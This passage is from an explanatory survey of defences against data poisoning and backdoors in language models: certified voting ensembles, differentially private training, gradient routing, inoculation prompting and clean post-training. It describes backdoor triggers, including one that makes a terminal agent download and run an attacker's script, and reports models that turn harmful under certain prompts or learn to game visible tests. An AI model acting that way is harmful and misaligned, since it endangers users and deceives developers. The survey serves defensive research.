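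Ghitu and Wicker define stability as every token staying the same, which is also stricter than most users need. Cleaning advice can start with "To" instead of "You" without harming anyone, but advice to mix bleach with ammonia is dangerous. Validity means that the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output, whatever else changes.

Validity is usually easier to certify than stability. Suppose 1,000 models give 450 votes to one token, 350 to another, 200 to a third and none to a harmful token. The lead is 100, so the stability certificate covers only 49 changes. To make the harmful token win, the attacker has to give it more votes than both leading tokens. The way that needs the fewest changes is to take votes from the first until it is level with the second, then from both. After 266 changes, the harmful token has 266 votes, but the two leaders have 534 between them,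 so one of them must have at least 267. The validity certificate therefore covers 266 changes. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates this number for any set of votes.

One study tested this defence on tool calls, the instructions an AI agent uses to run other software. It split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on each. For the typical test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid tool call. This guaranteed minimum, called a certificate, is almost the highest possible with 500 models. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning, so many of the answers with strong certificates were wrong.

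Each request took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all 500 models in parallel would remove the delay but would not reduce the computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each copy let the copies share the rest and cut the time per request to about a sixth, but accuracy fell to 54% and the typical certificate fell to 163 changes.

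The results for stability are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preference data into 20 parts and trained three small language models on it. With run-off voting, a very small attack of one changed example could not, on average, alter the first eight tokens (roughly six words) of an answer. Against nine changed examples, this protection fell to about one token.

The ensembles did better against an actual attack than these figures suggest. The attack poisoned 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a target such as Tesla or Starbucks. Across three models, four targets and two levels of output randomness, it succeeded between 1% and 49% of the time against single models and less than 6% of the time against every ensemble.

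No certificate applies to an attack this large. The comparison may also make the ensembles look better than they are, because Ghitu and Wicker kept the total amount of training equal by giving the single model 5,000 updates and each of the 20 models 250. With fewer updates, each of the 20 had less chance to learn anything, including the backdoor.

### Dishonest suppliers

Each of these certificates holds only up to a certain number of poisoned examples. A dishonest supplier can poison every example it provides, and splitting the data without regard to its source will scatter those examples across all the parts. A developer who knows which supplier each example came from could instead train one model on each supplier's data. Each dishonest supplier would then control only one vote, and a lead of three votes would survive one dishonest supplier.

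Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, use this kind of split to produce a single model. They fine-tune one teacher on each source, then have the teachers jointly write new answers to all the training prompts. For each possible next token, they take the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, and rescale the results to add up to 1. If one teacher has learned to give a token a probability of 50% and another still gives it 1%, averaging would give 25.5%, while taking the minimum gives 1% before rescaling. They then train a fresh student on the new answers, so only one model has to run in use.

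In tests, the student kept the habit of ending answers with a joke, which both sources taught, while the method suppressed habits that came from only one source. These included a preference for pandas or eagles passed on through number sequences, as in subliminal learning. The method relies on more sources teaching the wanted behaviour than teach any unwanted one, so it would fail if several suppliers had copied from the same poisoned dataset.

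Training a student on the teachers' answers also breaks the simple proof. The student's training data is safe if every answer has a certificate, but an attacker may be able to change any that don't, and the student learns from those too.

### Why pretraining is still uncovered

A certificate against 250 planted documents requires a lead of 501 votes, and so at least 501 models that all agree. If a developer divided 11 trillion tokens among 501 models, each would get about 22 billion. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 1.1 billion parameters. The same text could train one model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and a vote among the small models is unlikely to match it on hard tasks. The developer would also have to run all 501 models to generate each token.

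Researchers have therefore applied certificates to the small datasets used after pretraining. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue et al., 2025) certifies an image classifier that uses a pretrained model such as CLIP and a few labelled examples of each class. The classifier discards the largest and smallest distances between a new image and the examples, much like a trimmed mean, instead of taking a vote. In one test, 92% of its answers were correct and certified against three poisoned examples, compared with 70% for the best earlier method. The proof does not cover poisoning of the pretrained model itself.

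Ghitu and Wicker's certificates have the same gap. All 500 of their tool-calling models are copies of one pretrained model, each fine-tuned differently. If a backdoor planted during pretraining survived the fine-tuning, all 500 could respond to its trigger in the same way. The attacker's output would then win the vote unanimously and receive the largest possible certificate.

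## Limiting how far any one example can move the model

Voting limits how many models an example can affect, so it requires training many models. A developer can instead train one model on all the data and limit how far each example can move it. The main method, differential privacy, comes from research on privacy. A hospital that trains a model on patient records doesn't want outsiders to work out from the model whether a particular patient was in the data. Differential privacy prevents this by ensuring that adding or removing any one record barely changes the chances of ending up with any particular model. The same guarantee limits the effect of a poisoned record.

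### Private training, step by step

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each step of training works as follows:

1. Pick a batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate the gradient gᵢ of each example separately. (Ordinary training needs only the average.)
3. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that is longer than a limit C to length C, without changing its direction.
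4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to the total for each parameter, and divide by the expected batch size b.
5. Update the parameters with the result.

As a formula, with η for the learning rate and ‖gᵢ‖ for the length of a gradient, the update is

w_new = w − (η/b) × (Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.

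Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1. If one example's gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). If another's is (0.3, 0.4), its length is 0.5 and it stays as it is. Without clipping, the first example would move the model ten times as far as the second. With clipping, it moves the model twice as far. Unlike SEVER and similar methods, clipping doesn't require judging which examples are suspicious.

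With clipping, one example can move the parameters by at most ηC/b in a single step. These small changes can still add up over thousands of steps, so the method also needs noise. If the noise is about as large as the most that one example can contribute, training with or without that example produces much the same range of models.

### From privacy to poisoning

Training is (ε_DP, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

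P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(ε_DP) × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here M(D) is the model that comes out of training on D, and the probabilities are over the random choices made during training. A smaller ε_DP gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. (Privacy researchers write ε_DP as plain ε, but it has nothing to do with the poison share.)

To apply this to poisoning, let S be all the models that show some planted behaviour. Let p₀ be the chance of getting such a model from clean data, and pₖ the chance after an attacker has planted k examples. One poisoned example gives

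p₁ ≤ e^(ε_DP) p₀ + δ

The dataset with two poisoned examples differs from the dataset with one by a single example, so the same rule applies again:

p₂ ≤ e^(ε_DP) p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε_DP) p₀ + δ(1 + e^(ε_DP))

After k rounds the bound is

pₖ ≤ e^(kε_DP) p₀ + δ (e^(kε_DP) − 1) / (e^(ε_DP) − 1)

This holds for any behaviour and any trigger, even against an attacker who knows the data and the training method but not the random noise. But the bound grows exponentially with k. The table shows the bound, ignoring δ, for a behaviour that clean training would produce once in a million runs.

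| Poisoned examples | Bound at ε_DP = 2 | Bound at ε_DP = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.0001% |
| 7 | none (over 100%) | 0.0001% |
| 100 | none | 0.015% |
| 250 | none | 27% |

At ε_DP = 2, five poisoned examples could raise the chance from one in a million to about 2%, and with seven the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%. With 250 examples, the bound limits the chance only if ε_DP is below ln(1,000,000)/250, or about 0.055. Keeping the chance near 2% would require an ε_DP of 0.04.

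The δ term can matter too. With five examples and ε_DP = 2, it adds only 0.00004 percentage points if δ is about 10⁻¹⁰. If δ is 10⁻⁵, as in some experiments on small datasets, it adds 3.4 points, more than the main term.

Applying the one-example rule k times overstates the danger. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a tighter calculation that considers all k changes at once. Suppose that training produced a single number with normally distributed noise, and that each poisoned example could shift it by 0.33 standard deviations. This corresponds to an ε_DP of 2 with a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. A one-in-a-million result lies 4.75 standard deviations from the mean. Seven poisoned examples could shift the mean 2.31 standard deviations towards that result, leaving a gap of 2.44 and raising its probability to 0.7%. With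 14 examples, the probability is about 45%. The direct calculation therefore roughly doubles the number of examples covered, but that number is still far below 250.

These are also probabilities over many possible training runs. To certify a model's answer to a particular input, a developer has to train many models, each with fresh noise, and estimate how often they would give each answer. The 2026 work did this for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. For language models, it would bring back much of the computation that voting requires.

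### Protection beyond the proof

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a version of the k-example bound and then attacked private models to test how closely they could approach it. They used models simpler than neural networks and added the noise to the training objective or the finished parameters instead of to each gradient.

In one test, the attacker wanted a model trained on 310 orthopaedic patients to classify ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. In another, the attacker wanted a model to rate a low-quality wine highly. Both attacks worked when the attacker could alter enough records. For the wine, changing 100 of 1,598 records was enough at ε_DP = 1, where the bound for a one-in-a-million behaviour no longer limits the attacker beyond 13 altered records. In every experiment the attacks did less damage than the proof allowed.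 Ma and colleagues suggest that the proof may be too pessimistic because it ignores how the particular model learns, or that their attacks may have been too weak. Only the first explanation would mean that defenders are safer than the proof guarantees.

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested whether clipping and noise work in practice, regardless of what can be proved. They had noticed that poisoned examples tend to have longer gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. The difference in length is greatest when a developer updates a trained model, because the model already fits the clean data and so the clean gradients are short. In one successful attack on such a model, the poisoned gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as a clean one. With DP-SGD the ratio fell to 1.1,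 and the attack failed.

When an attacker had a single correctly labelled poisoned example, clipping alone cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 9% on shopping records. On CIFAR-10 it cut the rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. Looser settings with some noise gave the same protection and reduced the loss to 15%. Many of these settings offered no meaningful privacy, since clipping without noise guarantees none.

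The method did worse against many poisoned examples. On the shopping records, clipping raised the average number of poisoned examples an attacker needed from 1.1 to 5.4, but about 95% of attacks still succeeded. Clipping limits each gradient, but several poisoned gradients in one batch can still add up. Adding heavy noise reduced the success rate to 7% and raised the average number needed to 27.5, but the model lost three-quarters of its accuracy.

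DP-SGD also failed against a strong attack on overall accuracy, and with tight clipping it made the damage slightly worse. The attack used 4,320 poisoned images, all copies of just three. Hong and colleagues call it unrealistic, but Koh and colleagues exploited the same weakness with tight clusters that didn't need exact copies.

### How the idea has fared since

Later results are mixed. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which introduced the gradient-matching attack, reports that adding enough gradient noise to bring the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 below 15% reduced the model's accuracy by more than 20%. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, also found that more noise lowered both the backdoor's success and the model's accuracy, at a rate that depended on the optimiser.

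Razmi and colleagues compared DP-SGD with PATE, a private method that adds noise to the votes of models trained on separate parts of the data. PATE worked against backdoors, which they attribute more to the separate models than to the noise. They also tested methods that keep only the labels private. These methods need less noise and sometimes gave a better balance of accuracy and protection, but they do not guarantee that the rest of an example stays private.

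The most relevant test for language models is in *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), which fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Some of the 67,349 training examples contained a nonsense word as a trigger and had the attacker's label. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Poisoned examples | No defence | ε_DP = 8 | ε_DP = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
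| 67 | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

With 67 poisoned examples, private training almost eliminated a backdoor that otherwise worked nearly every time. The proof doesn't account for this protection, because at ε_DP = 8 its bound for a one-in-a-million behaviour is already useless for two examples. The two privacy levels also gave similar protection, although their guarantees are very different. These results fit an earlier analysis, cited by Waheed and colleagues, that attributes the benefit of DP-SGD against poisoning to clipping alone.

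The protection was gone by 3,367 poisoned examples. When enough examples teach the same thing, the training program treats them like any other pattern in the data. A text filter that deletes out-of-place words worked better here, holding the attack's success rate to about 8% at every poison count, but it would do little against a trigger that fits naturally into a sentence.

Private training lowered accuracy from 95.8% by at most 2 percentage points at ε_DP = 8 and 7.6 points at ε_DP = 1. But sorting reviews into two classes is an easy task. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested DP-SGD as a protection against data theft and found that it cut a language model's accuracy on mathematics by 67% to 91% at ε_DP values from 4 to 100.

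### What private pretraining costs

Google trained a language model with 1 billion parameters, described in *VaultGemma* (2025), using differential privacy from the start. It was the largest such model with downloadable weights when it came out. Its privacy guarantee is ε_DP ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, because noise matters less when more gradients are averaged. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips and processed about 53 trillion tokens, including repeats. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that computing a separate gradient for each example raises memory use and training time well above those of ordinary training.

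The table compares the result with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Based on this evidence, Google estimates that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. The gap is widest on trivia, as expected, because private training limits what a model can learn from a few documents. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), an average of 43% of VaultGemma's factual statements in texts about AI were correct, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 and 28% for GPT-2. On science topics, the figures were 40%, 50% and 39%, respectively.

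The guarantee covers little poison because it protects only single sequences of 1,024 tokens. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, the bound covers six sequences. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. A document of that length would take up at least two sequences, so six sequences would hold at most three documents. Google's data mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting separately. If an attacker's document happened to be repeated seven times, it would fill at least 14 sequences, and the bound would give no protection.

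In practice VaultGemma may resist far more poison than this, as the film-review model did. Google tested about a million passages from the training data and found no sign that the model had memorised any of them, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some. But a model that doesn't memorise single passages could still learn a response repeated across 250 documents, and the report on VaultGemma does not include a poisoning test.

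### Bounding every parameter

Differential privacy adds noise so that the effect of an example is hard to distinguish from chance. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the models that an attacker could have produced. It computes an interval for each parameter, guaranteed to contain the parameter's value whatever the attacker did within a stated budget, and updates the intervals at every step of training.

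Suppose a model has one parameter and is trained with batches of 100 examples, a learning rate of 0.1 and gradients clipped to between −1 and 1. An attacker who replaces one example in the batch changes the sum of the gradients by at most 2, so after the first step the parameter is within 0.1 × 2/100, or 0.002, of the value it would have had without the attack. In the second step, the attacker can replace another example. The gradients of the clean examples are now uncertain too, because they depend on the parameter's exact value, so this bound can grow by more than 0.002.

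When training ends, the developer checks whether any parameter values inside the intervals would change the model's answer to a given input. If none would, the answer has a certificate. The certificate applies to the actual model rather than to an average over random training runs, and it needs neither noise nor a second model. It assumes that the attacker can't affect the starting parameters, the training settings or the order of the data.

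The intervals are always wide enough to be safe, but they can be far too wide to be useful. Sosnin and colleagues measured the excess on a toy problem with 128 data points and a ten-parameter model, where the attacker could flip one label. An exact method, which treats all of training as one optimisation problem, took 54 minutes and gave intervals with a total width of 15.3. The simple method took two seconds and gave a total width of 340. Much of the excess arises because the simple method lets every parameter take its worst value at once, although no single attack could achieve that.

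The larger tests used only the simple intervals:

- For handwritten digits with flipped labels, the researchers compressed each image to 32 numbers. The method took seconds, while Levine and Feizi's vote among 3,000 models took about 20 hours. The vote gave stronger certificates at every attack size.
- For retinal scans, they used a small network with two convolutional layers and fine-tuned only its last layer, in batches of 6,000. Up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the model before fine-tuning. Against backdoors it was much weaker. A trigger that changed each pixel by just 0.009 was enough to bring guaranteed accuracy below 50%, even with no poison in the training data.
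- For a network that steers a car, they again fine-tuned only the final layers, and the limits on its error widened quickly as the attacker gained more control over the labels.

The bounds get looser with more parameters, more layers, more passes through the data and more than two classes, and tighter with larger batches. A language model has billions of parameters and predicts each token from a vocabulary that can exceed 200,000, so even very large batches are unlikely to make such intervals useful for pretraining. They may be more realistic to use in a voting ensemble of small models, which Sosnin and colleagues leave for future work. The intervals could sometimes prove that a poisoned example can't change a model's vote, which would make the ensemble's certificates larger.

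## Confining what doubtful data teaches

Private training limits how much the model can learn from every example, including the good ones. A developer who has some idea which data is doubtful can limit only what the model learns from that data. They can store it in a part of the model that they later delete, or train the model to show it only in certain contexts. Some of these methods need labels for part of the doubtful data, while others need only a description of the behaviour to avoid.

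### Parameters set aside for deletion

In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed choosing which parameters each example may change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves a small part of the network for unwanted knowledge. When training on an example z labelled as unwanted, it multiplies the gradient by a mask m, which is 1 for reserved parameters and 0 for all others:

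w_new = w − η m ∇ℓ(w, z)

If the gradient is (2, −1), the learning rate η is 0.1 and only the first parameter is reserved, the step lowers that parameter by 0.2 and leaves the other unchanged. SGTM has different rules for other data:

| Training text | Parameters used to predict it | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as wanted | All except reserved | All except reserved |
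| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rule for wanted text trains the main part of the network to work without the reserved parameters. After training, the developer sets those parameters to zero, which deletes whatever they had learned.

SGTM is meant for cases where some unwanted examples are unlabelled. A developer who had labels for all of them could remove them before training.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues noticed that what a network learns from unlabelled data also tends to end up in the reserved part if that data resembles the labelled data, an effect they call absorption. They trained a language model with 303 million parameters and confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single number in its activations. That number also became linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not confined those words. A likely reason is that once the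 network has learned something useful in the reserved part from labelled examples, it also uses it for similar text, so training on that text mostly adjusts the same parameters.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They hid the labels of some Spanish stories from SGTM and compared the result with that of a filter that missed the same stories.

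When they hid 20% of the labels, the model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The researchers call the ratio between these two numbers leakage:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. The Spanish data totalled about 720 million tokens, so SGTM with labels for 80% of them did as well as a filter with 99.87% recall. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the labels hidden. It was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

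SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did at most levels of label quality, but not when the labels caught all the Spanish. It also made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the labels hidden, the SGTM model's English was about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training. The loss in English was greatest when the labels were accurate, which is also when a developer least needs SGTM.

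### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The researchers also trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using the site's topic classifier to label biology articles. These labels had natural gaps, since an article classified under medicine may also contain biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

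The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. High figures are desirable for biology but undesirable for everything else.

| Subject | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. The filters' figures for general knowledge are negative because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on more general text. SGTM's penalty in general knowledge is therefore about 14% to 17% when it is compared with the filtered models instead of an ordinary one.

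The SGTM model was slow to relearn the deleted knowledge. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned it on a mixture containing biology, it needed 92 million tokens of biology to match the ordinary model, the same number as the strictly filtered model. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through an unlearning procedure needed only 13 million.

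Keeping the reserved part has limited use. Even before deletion, the SGTM model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, so it had learned little of value from the doubtful data. Looser masking lowered the penalty before deletion to 30%, and deletion still raised it to 88%.

### Separate modules for separate subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a module for each sensitive subject, made up of a small group of neurons in every layer. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module and only sometimes trains the rest of the network. The developer can then remove a subject by switching off its module.

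The main test used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, and the general text had 16 billion. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that four switches give 16 versions of the model from one training run. Switching off a module removed a subject about as well as filtering it out of the training data, with little effect on general performance. The removal also held up about as well as filtering when the model was fine-tuned on half a million tokens of the removed subject.

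GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The evidence is weaker for the two largest sizes, because the researchers trained each only once, and the largest did unexpectedly well on the subject it was meant to keep. Turning a module off put larger models further behind ordinary models of the same size, but they were still better at the removed subjects than smaller models.

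With complete labels, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. The researchers trained a model on general text only, then taught it each subject through a small detachable add-on called a LoRA adapter. When half the training data had no labels, the GRAM model after removal predicted the sensitive subjects as well as an ordinary model that was 60% of the way through training. The filtered and LoRA models both matched an ordinary model that was 85% of the way through. Absorption would explain this difference, though Roland and colleagues have not confirmed it.

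Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in its production models and is not sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform tasks, and nobody yet knows whether the separation survives post-training.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting does not change the network's structure. The developer inserts an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour into the training examples, then omits it when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) arrived at the idea separately, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

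Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the loss is −ln p, and training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. Then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so the push is about a twentieth as strong.

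Wichers and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of flawed data, which taught models to write code that passed only the visible test, to rate restaurant reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance, to agree with users' wrong answers in maths, or to write abusive replies. Inoculation reduced all four habits, while the models still learned most of what the data was meant to teach. Every solution in the coding data passed only the visible test, yet with two of the four instructions, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training.

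The method also reduces emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model harmful more generally. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, it cut the rate of emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. In the maths test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". A useful rule is to test instructions before training and choose the one that most strongly produces the bad behaviour. How strongly an instruction did so correlated with its success in four of five cases, at 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the model had no instruction training and did not follow the instructions.

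Developers also have to know what behaviour they want to prevent. Early results suggested that inoculation weakens over longer training. Inoculation also made two of six models more willing to misbehave when asked. Suppressing a bad behaviour may not teach the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

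An inoculated model has often still learned the unwanted behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), but it gave harmful answers when given a benign one, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Models trained on secure code did not give harmful answers under these prompts.

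*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation instruction as a learned trigger, which seems right. Similar prompts can also act as triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when it produces activations closer to those the instruction produces. This is a better guide to which prompts will act as triggers than similarity of wording.

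Part of the benefit of inoculation prompting may come simply from using different prompts in training and in use. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that any fixed prompt can tie what a model learns, including the skills the developer wants, to that prompt. Varying the prompt's wording helped the wanted traits appear without it, but also brought back the unwanted ones.

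Inoculation seems to work better when the model writes its own training examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then tested it on other questions with the inoculation instruction restored. It gave harmful answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. Mallen, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues' paper, notes that general instructions have worked well in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts, while fine-tuning on fixed examples has needed more specific instructions. Planted documents are always written by someone else, so inoculation probably works less well on them.

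Mixing bad data with good data can also hide a behaviour. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary conversation, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 almost never gave harmful answers to standard questions. When a system prompt told them to format their answers like code, they gave harmful answers 22% and 31% of the time, respectively. A developer who dilutes doubtful data and runs only standard tests could therefore wrongly conclude that the data did no harm.

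### Tags for quality or source

Developers can also put a tag such as "unverified" or "low quality" before doubtful text. The model learns what text to expect after each tag, and the developer supplies the tag for good text when the model is used. Tan and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which adding such descriptions during pretraining improved models' later behaviour. Tagging requires labels for both good and bad text, while inoculation needs only a description of the bad behaviour.

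A tag has to mean something to the model. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a "quarantine" token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens of text explaining it. The text described AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing dangerous financial, medical or sports advice, with the tag in the system prompt.

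Without the tag, this model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but had never learned what the tag meant. Its average rate on broader tests of misbehaviour was 17%, compared with 41%. It still picked up harmless features of the data, such as answering in German. A new token also has the advantage that developers can stop the model from generating it.

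Ordinary inoculation prompting nevertheless did better at preventing risky advice and about as well on the broader tests. The benefits of the tag did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Even without the tag, prompts that resembled the fine-tuning prompts brought back some of the bad behaviour.

### Tests against backdoors

Most of this evidence concerns subjects a classifier can recognise or flaws a developer can describe. An attacker who plants a backdoor tries to make it hard to recognise or describe. Two experiments tested inoculation against backdoors.

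Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a strange string of characters in the prompt, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The string then made the model give harmful answers to other questions. This trigger became much weaker when the researchers added an instruction to the training data saying that the assistant was malicious only when "an unusual token" appeared. They did not have to name the string or know which examples were poisoned. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual behaviour" after an unusual token also worked, but instructions that did not mention a trigger were much less effective.

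This result is encouraging, but half of the data was poisoned and the trigger was unusual, as the instruction described. A developer would also have to suspect this kind of backdoor in advance. If the trigger were a common topic or a date, the instruction would be inaccurate, and inaccurate instructions generally worked poorly in the other experiments.

Dubiński and colleagues used a smaller share of poison, 90 examples among about 3,000 harmless ones. The answers in those 90 matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the prompts all asked for the same odd format. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt asked for that format. They then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Four never gave the name and three gave it at most 1% of the time, but the inoculation failed completely in one.

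But when the researchers restored the instruction, the rate rose to almost 100%, far above the undefended model's. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the training run. A company building a game might write a prompt like that without knowing about the backdoor. A different inoculation instruction, about well-known people of the 20th century, suppressed the behaviour in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. A developer could not have told beforehand from these results which instruction was safer.

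For gradient routing, the experiments on Spanish, biology and the four GRAM subjects give only indirect evidence about poisoning. If poisoned documents leaked at the same 0.7% rate as the Spanish stories, an attacker would need more than 35,000 of them to have the effect that 250 would have without routing. But absorption depends on unlabelled examples resembling labelled ones, and an attacker planting a new backdoor can make sure they don't. Unlabelled poison that looks like ordinary English would probably train the main part of the network, which the developer keeps. Roland and colleagues removed labels at random in their test and list non-random label errors, such as those an attacker would deliberately cause, as an open question.

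Absorption might work better after someone has found part of an attack. A developer could label the known examples, retrain, and hope that the model stores what it learns from the undiscovered ones in the same parameters. This would also require stricter settings than GRAM used, because labelled text trained the general parameters of its 800-million-parameter models about half the time.

Labelling data by source instead of content would make it harder for an attacker to keep text out of the reserved part of the network by changing its wording. A developer could confine what the network learns from unknown websites to one module, and switch that module off for sensitive work, such as running commands on a company's computers. The rest of the network would have learned only from trusted sources, so it would lack anything found only on the open web.

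## Repairing the model after training on poisoned data

Poisoned web text would matter much less if clean post-training erased whatever an attacker had planted in the pretraining data. Hu and colleagues tested whether it does, using AI agents that carry out requests by typing commands into a terminal.

Researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison. The poison linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. They then trained each model on clean data in three stages: fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks.

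The researchers used two kinds of trigger. One was a file path containing a certain company's name, which could turn up in a user's own request. The other was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page.

Each finished model got about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger and 32 tries at each. A prompt counted as a success for the attacker if at least one try produced the planted command. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. But it can make a weak backdoor look strong. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

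1 − (1 − p)³²

which is already 81% when p is 5%. The table therefore gives the single-try rates too.

| Model size | Everyday trigger, 32 tries | Everyday trigger, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
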